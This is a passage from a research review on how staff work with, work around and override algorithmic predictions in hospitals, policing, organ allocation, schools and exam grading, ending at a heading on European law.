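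The nurses worked out for themselves how to make the calls. Sandhu (2020) interviewed eight of them and seven emergency physicians in early 2019 for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. Nurses often waited until they could discuss several patients from the same area of the department in one call, and they avoided calling just before a shift change. Some began by asking whether it was a good time and listened for how busy the physician sounded. They also read the patient's chart before calling so that they could mention details such as the cough that had brought the patient in or antibiotics already given. Sendak and colleagues, who built the system, had not planned for these chart reviews.

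The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish and her colleague Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the project for two years. In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), a report for the research institute Data & Society, they call this "repair work", the term Saxena and Guha use for the Wisconsin caseworkers' adjustments. The tool had upset the usual relations between doctors and nurses. According to Data & Society's introduction to a talk on the project, the nurses restored those relations partly by using what they knew about the team's schedules and by asking after the physicians to gauge their moods.

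Physicians sometimes asked why a patient's card was red, but the nurses couldn't say because the model's output doesn't include reasons. Early on, some physicians also worried that they could be sued if they declined to treat a flagged patient who then developed sepsis. However, they told Sandhu that they listened to a caller right away but were likely to ignore a pop-up. They still disliked the interruptions, especially when they learned nothing new from a call. One was confident that ordering a blood culture would lead to a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later.

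A nurse who judges when to call also decides how long a patient waits. Sandhu describes calls grouped by area, which is more plausible than Hao's report that the nurses settled on one call a day for all high-risk patients. Sepsis at Duke began about two hours after admission on average, so a daily call can hardly have been the rule for urgent cases. Nurses sometimes waited for more results to appear in the record, although the model already predicted well in a patient's first hour. One described waiting an hour or two for a physician who was busy resuscitating someone. None of these accounts measures how such delays affected patients.

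It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the model. Hao reports that managers and clinicians thought sepsis deaths had fallen dramatically, but this evidence was anecdotal. Royer (2020), whose summary of Elish and Watkins's report is also titled *Repairing Innovation*, writes that the two researchers wondered whether the calls had helped mainly by keeping sepsis in physicians' minds. One physician told Sandhu about imagining the Sepsis Watch staff upstairs looking down, and about waiting for their call. The hospital could have tested the model's contribution by having nurses phone about patients chosen by the model on some days and by an ordinary checklist on others.

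### Intelligence officers in the Dutch police

Duke's physicians could go and look at a patient themselves when they doubted a nurse. Managers in the Dutch police did not make a habit of checking on their brokers, who eventually replaced the algorithm without telling them.

*Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) describes 31 months of fieldwork at a police station in a large Dutch city, with 565 hours of observation and 33 interviews. Waardenburg also published the study with colleagues, as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2021). The police had developed the Criminal Anticipation System (CAS), a program that predicts where and when crimes such as burglary are most likely. It divides the map into 125-metre squares and the week into four-hour blocks.

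Police managers were supposed to use the CAS map to decide where to send officers, but they never really looked at it. Instead, the station's intelligence officers, in a department of about 15 people, ended up reading it. Until then they had mostly searched databases for colleagues, and the work had little status. The data scientists who ran CAS assumed that the intelligence officers could explain its predictions without knowing how it made them.

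At first the intelligence officers just passed the predictions on. With 42 time blocks in a week and four types of crime, they had to make 168 selections from a menu and type the results into a document. One recalled that doing it well took a day or two. The managers found the lists too long and tended to ignore them.

So the officers tried to find out why a square turned red. The data scientists gave them the full list of variables, which didn't show which ones had mattered in a given case. One officer said that even the top three would help. The data scientists replied that the mathematics was too complex, but it may not have been. *Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) reports that CAS ran on logistic regression, a fairly simple method that gives each variable a weight. If CAS still did when the officers asked, the data scientists could have listed the variables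 that contributed most to each red square.

The officers searched the police records for explanations and found an apparent fault in how CAS timed burglaries. People who come home from work to a burgled house know only that it happened between, say, eight in the morning and six in the evening. CAS seemed to count these burglaries as happening at the start of that period, which would explain why it predicted so many in the morning. The officers suggested a different calculation, but the data scientists replied that theirs was the only scientifically proven one. When an officer pointed out that CAS was predicting car break-ins where cars weren't allowed, a data scientist insisted that the place was a parking area.

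The intelligence officers had more success with the police. They sat down with patrol officers over printed predictions and learned that managers wanted short, concrete advice. They cut the predicted time blocks they presented from an average of 28 to five, and the locations from 56 to two. They also added details that CAS didn't supply, such as outdated locks on the houses or the names of suspects who had been active nearby. Burglaries in the station's area fell by 47 percent in a year, and the station won a national award. Managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm, although Waardenburg notes that other factors could explain the drop, such as burglars moving into cybercrime. Managers began setting aside about 20 minutes of their meetings for the intelligence officers' advice.

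By then the officers trusted their own searches more than CAS. They had the local IT desk build an Excel tool that sorted past crimes in ways they could follow, and used CAS mainly to double-check conclusions they had already reached. They presented their advice on a single slide without giving its source, and the head of the department said they should keep these choices from management. In meetings, managers looked at their phones during the explanation, then usually did what the officers recommended, and never noticed the switch away from CAS. Waardenburg and colleagues had already found, 23 months into the fieldwork, that police officers were becoming more convinced that the algorithm was objective even as its advice came to depend more on human judgement.

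This may have improved the advice. The intelligence officers had spotted plausible faults and used more sources than CAS did. But nobody compared their recommendations with the original predictions, and some of their rules look doubtful. The officers deleted burglary predictions when there had been no burglaries the week before, which would remove many of the predictions that gave managers new information. Adding suspects' names turned a forecast about a place into a reason to watch particular people, who would have had no way to know or object.

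The concurrence rate at those meetings would have been high, but it would have measured managers' trust in the intelligence officers, not in CAS. Waardenburg followed one station closely, so her study can't show how common this was. At regional and national meetings, though, intelligence officers from other stations also talked about the need to replace the predictions.

### Two caseworkers and 20 places

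When an agency ranks clients for scarce help, a caseworker who knows the workarounds can get clients places that would otherwise have gone to another caseworker's clients. Suppose caseworkers A and B each have 50 clients, five at every score from 1 to 10, and the 20 highest-scoring clients get housing. Each caseworker's ten clients with scores of 9 or 10 get a place.

Now suppose A has learned how to word the answers so that every client gains two points, and B hasn't. A's clients with true scores of 10, 9 and 8 get 12, 11 and 10 on the form. Among B's clients, only those with a 10 can match any of these scores, and they tie with A's clients whose true score is 8.

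| True score | A's clients housed, before | B's clients housed, before | A's clients housed, after | B's clients housed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 15 | 5 |

Five people with a true score of 8 have displaced five with a 9. The result is the same if the form caps scores at 10, because exactly 20 people then score 10.

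An auditor might well miss this, because the average true score of the people housed falls only from 9.5 to 9.25, and the auditor would see the inflated scores rather than the true ones. The five people who lost their places have no reason to suspect that their caseworker's inexperience caused it. If B learned the same trick, the split would return to ten each. This is an argument for sharing what A knows, though an agency might prefer to fix the form.

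Asking A for a favour is a poor substitute. If A helps B with one client whose true score is 9, that client rises to 11 and gets a place. Nine places are then left for ten clients tied on 10, so one of them misses out, and five of those ten are B's own clients with the greatest need.

### Organs offered out of order

The American organ transplant system shows something similar on a national scale, and it records who receives each organ. When a donor dies, one of 55 organ procurement organisations recovers the organs and finds patients for them. A computer ranks the compatible patients. For kidneys, the ranking depends mainly on how long they have waited. The organisation is supposed to offer the kidney to patients in that order through their transplant hospitals, which can decline on their behalf.

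In an out-of-sequence allocation, the organisation stops working down the list and offers the kidney to a hospital it expects to accept. That hospital can give the kidney to any of its patients, and the hospitals that were skipped may never know it was available. The organisation's staff need to know which surgeons will take which organs, and patients benefit if they happen to be registered with a hospital that receives these offers.

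This used to be rare. For all organs, the share of transplants that went out of sequence rose from about 1 in 45 in 2018 to nearly 1 in 5 in 2024, according to *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*, a 2026 paper on a change in how the system scores kidneys. Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, give the details for kidneys:

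| | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidneys transplanted out of sequence | 328 | 4,595 |
| Median place on the list where the organisation first left the order | 466 | 29 |
| Median number of hospitals offered the kidney before then* | 14 | 10 |

(*Only for donors whose other kidney had gone to a patient in the normal order.)

In 2024, 22.6 percent of kidney transplants from deceased donors were out of sequence. The count depends on how researchers interpret the codes that organisations enter when they skip someone. Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025), a law firm's summary of a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, gives 2,927 cases for 2023, or 16 percent. Yu and colleagues, who also searched the free-text comments, found 3,489 for the same year.

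Organisations still approach almost as many hospitals as before, so the fall from 466 to 29 doesn't necessarily mean that they now hardly try the list. A possible explanation is that new rules in 2021 widened the area from which the first candidates come, so the top of the list now includes patients from more hospitals.

#### Why organisations do it

Organisations say they place kidneys out of sequence to avoid wasting them. A kidney deteriorates on ice, and dozens of refusals can use up the time left to transplant it. Regulators also hold the organisations accountable for how many of the organs they recover are transplanted. Avoiding waste is a convincing explanation for some kidneys. *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation*, which covers 2022 and 2023, found that hospitals had declined a third of the kidneys placed out of sequence at least 100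 times each. But the share of kidneys placed out of sequence ranged from 0 to 43 percent across organisations, and differences in the kidneys alone seem unlikely to explain such a wide range.

Yu and colleagues tested the explanation by looking at 4,313 donors who had one kidney placed in the normal order and the other out of sequence. The kidney placed in order typically went to the ninth patient on the list, so these donors' kidneys were not generally unwanted. The other kidney typically went to someone at about number 462. Patients survived equally well with either kidney, and the kidneys lasted equally well.

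The two kidneys were not quite interchangeable, though. Of those that went out of sequence, 58 percent were right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and are often harder to implant. The out-of-sequence kidneys also spent longer on ice, typically 24 hours compared with 19 for the others, but the search for a taker could explain some of that difference.

#### Who gained

Patients who got the out-of-sequence kidney were better off in several respects than those who got the other kidney from the same donor:

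| | In the normal order | Out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Median years on dialysis, for those who had started it | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Transplanted before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| College degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |

If the hospitals that say yes quickly have more patients with private insurance, phoning those hospitals is enough to produce the pattern, even if no one meant to favour richer patients.

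Whether skipping the list is worth it depends on how many of the kidneys would otherwise have been discarded. If 30 out of 100 would have been, the practice adds 30 transplants and moves the other 70 from one patient to another. Nobody can observe that number directly. According to Hooper Lundy, the share of kidneys discarded rose by 6.8 percent between 2020 and 2023 while out-of-sequence transplants multiplied. This is discouraging, but organisations were also recovering more lower-quality kidneys, and the share might have risen further without the practice.

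#### The federal response

The health secretary issued a directive on out-of-sequence allocation on 21 February 2025. In May, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which oversees the transplant system, said that early data showed better compliance. HRSA (2025) told the national transplant network to teach its members the existing rules. The official definition for counting out-of-sequence cases was settled only in June 2025, according to the transplant registry's annual report on kidneys (SRTR). In August, the government launched a public dashboard, which the federal health department (HHS) says shows possible out-of-sequence patterns by organisation. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* put the out-of-sequence share for all organs at 19 percent in 2024 and 15.2 percent in June 2025.

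Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) reports that hospitals and organisations discarded fewer kidneys in 2025, although one might expect them to discard more if the decline was real. A single year's figures are weak evidence, though, because the number of deceased kidney donors also fell, from 15,937 to 15,274, and the mix of donors may have changed.

Better records are not enough if staff can edit them. In December 2025, HRSA objected to "open offers", in which a hospital accepts an organ for one patient and then gives it to a backup candidate. The procurement organisation typically changes the first patient's "yes" to a "no". The database then shows a refusal that never happened and no offer to the backup candidate who received the organ.

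Procurement organisations are still under pressure to place organs quickly. On 3 November 2026, the agency that runs Medicare finalised new rules for them. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes Its 2026 Organ Procurement Organization Rule* (2026) explains that the rules keep the performance-based system and are expected to open 35 service areas to competition. The agency dropped a proposed definition of "medically complex" organs because experts couldn't agree. A definition might have helped separate the kidneys that really are hard to place from the rest.

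Patients who know how the system works can use that knowledge too. Boston 25 News' *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* describes Katherine Screws, whose hospital had predicted a transplant in about six months. She was still waiting long afterwards when staff at a procurement organisation, in an unusual meeting, showed her how much hospitals differ in the organs they accept. She moved to a hospital across the country and had her transplant within weeks. One researcher quoted in the story says the speed of kidney transplants differs up to sixteenfold between hospitals. Screws also had to be able to move, which not every patient could afford or survive.

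### When the broker is off duty

A service that depends on a few people's knowledge works differently when they are away. Suppose k people on a ward know how to get an urgent order past the software, and each works a share p of all shifts. If their rosters are unrelated, the chance that none of them is on duty is

(1 − p)^k

If three people know a workaround and each works a quarter of shifts, scheduled independently, 42 percent of shifts have none of them on duty. If one resigns, that rises to 56 percent. The share is probably higher at night, at least where experienced staff can choose day shifts. A manager who knew who the three were could cut the overall share to 25 percent by scheduling them so that they never overlapped. But managers often don't know, because staff don't report workarounds to someone who might forbid them.

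The work can also be hard on the brokers. Data & Society describes the Duke nurses' repair work as often hidden and undervalued, and Royer's summary calls for proper pay for the new expertise. HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through* quotes STAT, a health news outlet, on the toll that managing physicians' reactions took on the nurses' well-being. The nurses did this work during paid shifts, but nobody had counted it as part of the job. Many still liked the role. One told Sandhu she would rather study Sepsis Watch than spend her shift turning and lifting patients.

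One argument for brokers is that they make services more resilient. No designer foresees every case, so somebody has to improvise, and one person who can do it well is better than none. The experience at Duke supports this view. The nurses spared physicians many false alarms, and Sendak and colleagues found that the nurses became expert at assessing patients from a distance, a skill the hospital didn't have before.

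The reply is convincing for the shifts when the broker is there. Over the longer term, it depends on whether the organisation learns from what the broker knows. Duke did learn, and after Sandhu's interviews it stopped requiring nurses to call physicians who had clearly ruled out sepsis or had already started treatment. In the Dutch police, the data scientists rejected the corrections they were offered, and the intelligence officers kept their later methods to themselves. If those officers had all left, the managers would have gone back to a map they had never learned to read, with its apparent faults uncorrected. Ruckenstein likewise found that the organisation learned little from the Finnish doctors' small fixes. Giving brokers an official role might help with some of this, but it would also change what colleagues are willing to tell them.

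### Finding out who knows what

Few studies measure how knowledge of workarounds is spread across a workforce. Ethnographers tend to follow the brokers, because they do the interesting work. These studies can show in detail what a broker does, but not how many colleagues could do the same or what happens to the clients of those who can't.

Researchers could start to fill the gap with a survey. They would ask everyone in an agency whom they go to when the system gives a result that seems wrong, then map the answers. If everyone in a team of 20 names two people, and three people receive 30 of the 40 nominations, the team depends heavily on those three. The people named most often may not be right, so the researchers should also give everyone the same few invented cases and see who can solve them.

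The next step is to link the map to clients' outcomes. Simply comparing the clients of staff who do and don't know a broker would mislead, because staff who know one may also be more experienced or have easier cases. It would help if the agency assigned new cases by rota, so that each client's caseworker was largely a matter of chance. Even then, if 60 percent of similar clients get a place when their caseworker has a broker to ask, and 50 percent do otherwise, a study would need almost 400 clients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. In practice it would need more, because each caseworker's habits affect all of their clients.

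When a broker leaves or goes on long leave, the researchers could also test the effect of the broker's help by using a difference-in-differences design to compare clients of colleagues who relied on the broker with clients of colleagues who didn't. But where places are limited, the second group of clients might do better after the broker goes, because other clients are no longer being moved ahead of them. The comparison would then exaggerate how much the broker's help had achieved.

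Organ allocation shows that part of this can be measured without a survey. HRSA's sample compliance report for procurement organisations includes the percentage of out-of-sequence organs that goes to each hospital, which directly measures who benefits from the informal route. A housing agency could similarly publish how many of each team's clients got a place after someone revised their score.

A survey needs more care, since it would produce a list of the people who know how to get round the rules. If staff thought managers would see the names, they would give the wrong ones or none. The researchers would have to keep the list confidential and report only how concentrated the knowledge is, even if managers wanted the names for a good purpose, such as making sure somebody on the night shift knows what to do.

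## How do teachers and schools respond to predictions and rankings of pupils?

Many schools use early-warning systems to flag pupils who seem likely to drop out. Unlike a call to a child protection hotline, a flag rarely requires a decision that day. A counsellor can act on it the following week or do nothing, and the software looks the same in both cases. This makes overrides hard to count, so researchers have mostly measured what happened to the pupils.

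### From registers and marks to a list

The simplest systems apply a few cut-offs to attendance, behaviour and coursework records that schools already keep. One of them, the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS), flags pupils who have missed at least 10 percent of class time, failed a course, earned a low grade average or been suspended. A pupil who has missed 11 of the first 90 days and failed algebra would have two of these warning signs.

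Staff still have to do most of the work. REL Midwest's *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System*, a summary from a federally funded research centre, lists seven steps. A school sets up a team, uses the tool, reviews the data, interprets it, assigns pupils to some form of help, monitors their progress and evaluates the whole process. Interpreting the data is difficult because the warning signs don't show what caused them. A pupil with two warning signs may be ill, afraid of a classmate or looking after a younger brother, and each problem needs a different response.

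### A trial in 73 high schools

In *Getting students on track for graduation*, Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017) tested EWIMS in three Midwestern states during the 2014–15 school year. They randomly assigned 37 high schools to adopt it and 36 to carry on as usual. The trial covered 37,671 pupils in their first or second year of high school.

| Share of pupils who | EWIMS schools | Other schools | Statistically significant |
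|---|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10% of class time | 10% | 14% | Yes |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% | Yes |
| Had a grade average of 2.0 or lower | 17% | 19% | No |
| Were suspended at least once | 9% | 9% | No |
| Had too few credits to graduate on schedule | 14% | 14% | No |

For a school with 500 pupils in those two years, these estimates mean about 20 fewer pupils who were often absent and 25 fewer who failed a course.

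How EWIMS achieved this is unclear, because nearly all the schools implemented little of the seven-step process. According to AIR's *New Study Shows Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System Helps Get Students on Path to Graduation*, a press release from the institute behind the trial, schools found the process time-intensive. EWIMS schools were more likely to have a team dedicated to pupils at risk, but they didn't review data more often than the other schools or offer more kinds of help. Perhaps the teams gave the same help to different pupils, much as the Colorado child protection teams carried out the same number of investigations but chose different children.

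Another possibility is that some teachers marked more leniently. The marks came from teachers in schools that had adopted the system, and a teacher who knows that an F will put a pupil on a list may give a D instead. The results don't show that this happened, and it wouldn't explain the fall in absence.

The trial lasted one year, so it could not show whether more pupils graduated.

### Wisconsin's statewide scores

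Wisconsin ran a more elaborate system, the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), from 2012 to 2023. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, evaluated it with nearly a decade of data on more than 200,000 pupils. DEWS used over 40 facts about each middle school pupil, including test scores, family income, race and the size of the school, to estimate the chance that the pupil would finish high school on time. (A pupil who needed a fifth year therefore counted as a failure, although "dropout" suggests something worse.)

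The state published the scores online once a year. High school counsellors were the main users, sorting through each new intake with them. The state advised counsellors to start with the pupils labelled high-risk, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it did not prescribe what schools should do for those pupils or systematically record what they did.

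The predictions were fairly good. Nearly 97 percent of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70 percent of high-risk pupils. But the low-risk group was so large that, by these figures, a counsellor who looked only at the other two groups would have missed roughly a third of the pupils who didn't graduate on time.

The scores also differed by race among pupils who were equally likely to graduate. In groups with an actual graduation rate of 80 percent, the predicted chance of graduating was around 35 percent for white pupils and nearer 60 percent for non-white pupils. A school that worked up the list from the lowest score would have reached the white pupils first, although both groups faced the same risk.

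To find out whether the labels helped anyone, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just either side of a cut-off. DEWS labelled a pupil high-risk when

p + e < 0.785

where p is the predicted chance of graduating on time and e is a margin of error, which was about 0.03 for most pupils. The line therefore fell at a predicted chance of about 75.5 percent. A pupil at 75.4 percent and another at 75.6 percent are practically the same, but only the first got the high-risk label. If the label led schools to give effective help, pupils just below the line should have graduated more often than those just above it.

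The estimated gain in the graduation rate is 4.8 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2.0 to 11.6, so the data are also compatible with no gain. The estimate uses only 1,888 of the 200,000 pupils, because very few were close enough to the line. A gain of 5 points would be impressive, about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th.

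Even a precise estimate would measure only the effect of the label on pupils near the cutoff. A counsellor who ignored the labels and started with the lowest scores would treat pupils at 75.4 and 75.6 percent alike. The comparison would then show no effect, even if the list helped pupils at much higher risk. If the true effect is zero, the comparison can't show whether staff ignored the label or gave help that didn't work.

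The website's log is the only direct evidence of use. About two-thirds of districts logged in at least once a year between 2018 and 2021, and the effect estimates include only pupils in those districts. A district could download all its scores in a single visit, so we can't tell from the log whether a counsellor read them.

### Ranking schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about the pupil's school and district, then tested both on about 40,000 pupils. Of the 11 percent whom the full model put at highest risk, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent for the school-based model.

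Suppose the state gives each of those 4,400 or so pupils help that raises their chance of graduating by 5 points. About 220 more pupils would then graduate, whichever list the state uses. Pupils on the full model's list are at somewhat higher risk, but this makes no difference as long as everyone on both lists has room for the 5-point gain.

The argument depends on the help working equally well for both groups. If it instead prevented one in ten failures in each group, the full model's list would produce about 172 extra graduates and the school-based list about 141. Perdomo and colleagues point out that the school-based list could also produce more extra graduates than the full model's, because its pupils had better attendance and test scores and might need only a little help.

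Perdomo and colleagues' case for targeting help by school is strongest for a state deciding where to send money. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools produced a tenth of the state's dropouts, and money sent to a school can pay for smaller classes as well as help for individuals. The approach is less useful to a counsellor inside one of those schools, because it gives all the pupils there the same score. It also overlooks struggling pupils in successful schools, although Perdomo and colleagues expect staff there to have more time for them.

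### Advisers at Georgia State

Georgia State University kept much better records of what its staff did. From 2016 it took part in a randomised trial of intensive advising, in which specially trained advisers used an early-warning system and regularly reviewed students' degree plans. After four years, the 520 students in the programme had higher grades and more credits than the 517 with ordinary advisers, and after six years more of them had graduated. None of the ten other institutions in the trial found significant benefits.

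Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, examined whether the advisers used knowledge that an algorithm would lack. The advisers logged 5,269 meetings and chose from 20 interventions, such as telling a student to see an instructor. The researchers compared students who looked alike in the university's data. If those who received a particular intervention later did better or worse than the others, the adviser might have known something that the data didn't show.

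Five types of intervention passed this test. The researchers estimate that two in three of advisers' interventions were plausibly targeted in this way. The test can't prove targeting, because an intervention that works would also pass if advisers had picked students at random. But advisers often mentioned money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances in their notes, which makes targeting more likely.

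Even these records don't show how often advisers overrode the risk predictions, because the researchers had no access to the predictions the advisers had seen.

### Two scores for one applicant

An experiment at a selective American university tested more directly whether a score influences the people who see it. During the 2022 cycle, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 on each application, based on how likely the university was to admit similar applicants in the past. The score helped them decide what to read first and was meant to stop them overlooking strong candidates. It had no cut-offs and came with no recommendation.

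In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, researchers built two models of similar accuracy, one trained on a single earlier year of applications and the other on two. The models gave different scores to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants, and officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. Despite the paper's title, officers saw no measure of uncertainty and no sign that another model disagreed. This design let the researchers test the effect of a better or worse score without knowingly giving anyone a score from an inferior model.

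The two models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, with an average gap of about two points. The university admitted 4.4 percent of these applicants when officers saw the higher score and 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), and it did not grow consistently when the two scores were further apart.

The experiment rules out an effect much larger than one percentage point. Only 4 percent of applicants get in, so an increase of one point would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter. The experiment therefore shows that the scores weren't deciding who got in, but they may have had a modest influence.

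The officers may have paid the score little attention, or they may have used it but sensibly treated a 6 and an 8 as much the same. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also had no group of applications without a score, so it can't show whether having one changed decisions. The result resembles the pattern in Allegheny County, where scores shown only for information had much less effect than those that set a default.

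### England's 2020 exam grades

After the government cancelled England's summer exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, teachers ranked their pupils and an algorithm set the grades. This reversed the usual arrangement, in which an algorithm produces the ranking and staff make the decision.

For each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved and a rank order of the pupils. The exam regulator, Ofqual, describes how final grades were set in its interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Its model predicted how many of each grade a school should get in a subject, based on the school's past results and adjusted for the current pupils' results in earlier exams. The exam boards then assigned those grades to pupils in the teachers' rank order.

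Take a hypothetical class of 30 taking A levels, the exams that decide university places:

| Grade | Teacher's grades | Model's grades |
|---|---|---|
| A* | 6 | 3 |
| A | 9 | 6 |
| B | 12 | 12 |
| C | 3 | 9 |

Half of the 30 pupils in the class lose a grade. The fifth pupil in the ranking drops from an A* to an A, the twelfth from an A to a B and the twenty-fifth from a B to a C. The results would have been the same if the teacher had submitted an A* for every pupil and kept the same ranking.

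The teacher could therefore influence who got the three A*s but not how many there were. Pearson, one of the exam boards, told schools in its guide *Understanding how grades will be awarded in summer 2020* (2020) that their rank order would stand but that grades might move up or down. A teacher with an unusually strong class had no way to report this, and the grades could reflect it only if the pupils' earlier exam results already showed it. The teacher also had to rank one of two equally good pupils above the other, and they got different grades if the boundary fell between them.

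Small classes were an exception. If a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, counting both current and past entries, the model gave more weight to the teacher's grades. These grades tended to be generous, so private schools gained in particular because they often have small classes.

Ofqual had a reasonable case for adjusting teachers' grades. Without adjustment, the grades would have raised the share of A*s at A level from 7.7 to 13.9 percent in one year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some teachers also grade more generously than others, so pupils with strict teachers would have lost out.

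According to the report, 96.4 percent of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's. In the hypothetical class the figure is 100 percent, even though half the pupils were marked down. Someone can lose a university place over a single grade.

Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. Four days later, the government announced that they would get their teachers' grades instead, in effect overriding the algorithm for the whole country. According to *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, it did so because the process had produced too many inconsistent and unfair results.

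In a written statement to Parliament that September, Ofqual (2020) said it had known that the model would produce some anomalies, such as low grades for bright pupils at schools with poor past results. It estimated that this affected about 0.2 percent of grades, but it couldn't tell in advance which ones to change and was relying on appeals to correct them. Teachers gave their input before the model ran, and people could correct its mistakes only after pupils had received their results.

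Ofqual also argued that a better algorithm would have made little difference, because pupils would not accept a lower grade without a chance to sit the exam. Ofqual had an interest in saying so, since it had designed the algorithm. But Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also withdrew similar models, which suggests that the problem went beyond one faulty design. The promise of autumn exams didn't help much either, because many pupils couldn't have kept their university places while they waited.

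### Teachers and AI-suggested grades

AI grading tools again have teachers checking a machine's work. In a 2025 pilot with 19 schoolteachers, Tian, Liu and colleagues found that teachers valued the software's quick written feedback but distrusted its scores (*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, 2025).

Distrust doesn't guarantee that teachers will correct a bad score. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers an exercise already marked 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of its five answers were correct, so teachers could see that the work deserved either an 8 or a 2. Some teachers were told that the mark came from a colleague, and others that it came from an AI.

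| Deserved mark | Average error left, "colleague" | Average error left, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (the 5 was too harsh) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 2 (the 5 was too lenient) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected a harsh mark less fully when they thought an AI had given it. The estimated difference was 22 percent after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and about 14 percent in the raw averages. For lenient marks, believing that an AI had given the mark made no reliable difference. The effect appeared mainly among younger, more educated and more technically confident teachers, although the differences between groups are uncertain.

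The checklist had already identified the errors, so results could be worse in a real classroom. On the other hand, the survey had no pupils, and a pupil who gets a 5 for work worth an 8 may well complain.

In autumn 2025, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues ran an experiment with eleven teaching assistants who marked homework for a machine learning course at an American university (*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, 2026). For a randomly chosen half of the submissions, software showed the assistants a draft comment after they had marked an answer. They could use, edit or ignore the draft. The drafts made them 10.8 percentage points more likely to give any written feedback.

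When the assistants gave feedback on an answer that came with a draft, they used the draft 54 percent of the time. The share rose from 60 percent on the first assignment to 78 percent on the second, then fell to 34 percent by the fourth. They also wrote less feedback as the term went on, whether or not they had a draft, so growing workloads may explain the decline in draft use better than growing distrust.

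The software never suggested a mark, but for 3.9 percent of the answers with drafts, the assistants said they would have given a lower mark after reading the draft. Several said that drafts had caught mistakes they had missed. Because the assistants marked first, the software could act as a second reader without influencing their initial judgement. (A lower mark isn't always a fairer one, since the draft could also be wrong.)

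Commercial products produce far more data, but it is harder to interpret. Agilix's *What Three Million Graded Submissions Taught Us About Trust* reports that teachers approved its software's suggested feedback 48 percent of the time in spring 2025 and 63 percent a year later. Agilix, which sells the software, attributes the rise to better suggestions. It may be right, but approvals would also rise if teachers checked the suggestions less carefully.

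Changing a tool's default can prevent AI feedback from reaching students before a teacher has reviewed it. In EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, a teacher describes building software that sent AI feedback to students automatically, then removing that feature after a student thanked the teacher for words the AI had written. The software now holds every grade and comment until the teacher has reviewed it.

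### What schools don't record

A teacher can see the same pupil every day for a year, whereas a triage nurse may have only a few minutes with a patient. Much of the data in an early-warning system also comes from teachers, who record attendance and give marks. A class teacher therefore learns less from a risk score than a counsellor who has just been given 300 new pupils does. A teacher who ignores the score may be neglecting a useful warning, or may have spotted the problem months ago.

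Teachers can also respond in ways that no system records, such as moving a pupil to the front of the class, phoning a parent or having a quiet word after class. If the first attempt fails, they can try something else the next week. A hospital can compare the time of an alert with the time of the first antibiotic, but a school has no similar record of these responses.

Schools also wait a long time for outcomes. Almost five years pass between a Wisconsin pupil's eighth-grade score and graduation, and many teachers will have taught the pupil by then. When a high-risk pupil does graduate, the records don't show whether the score was wrong or somebody acted on it and succeeded.

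None of the early-warning studies described here reports an override rate, and most of the lists don't recommend a particular action that staff could override. To measure overrides, schools would first have to record which pupils a team discussed, what it decided to do and whether anyone did it.

AI grading is more promising for studying overrides because the software can store both the suggested mark and the final one. Researchers would still need independent examiners to re-mark a sample to tell good corrections from bad ones. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) registered a trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, to measure how often teachers accept AI grades, taking into account whether those grades are accurate.

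The grading studies don't cover software that suggests how to group pupils or what to teach next. Overrides of these suggestions would be harder to detect. A teacher who disagrees with a suggested grouping can read out different names. The software would record the suggestion, but a researcher would probably have to be in the room to see that the teacher ignored it.

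## What makes human oversight work in practice?

Most of the schools, hospitals and agencies described so far decided for themselves what staff should do with a score. In the European Union, two laws limit that choice, and both rely heavily on people's ability to catch the software's mistakes.

### What European law requires

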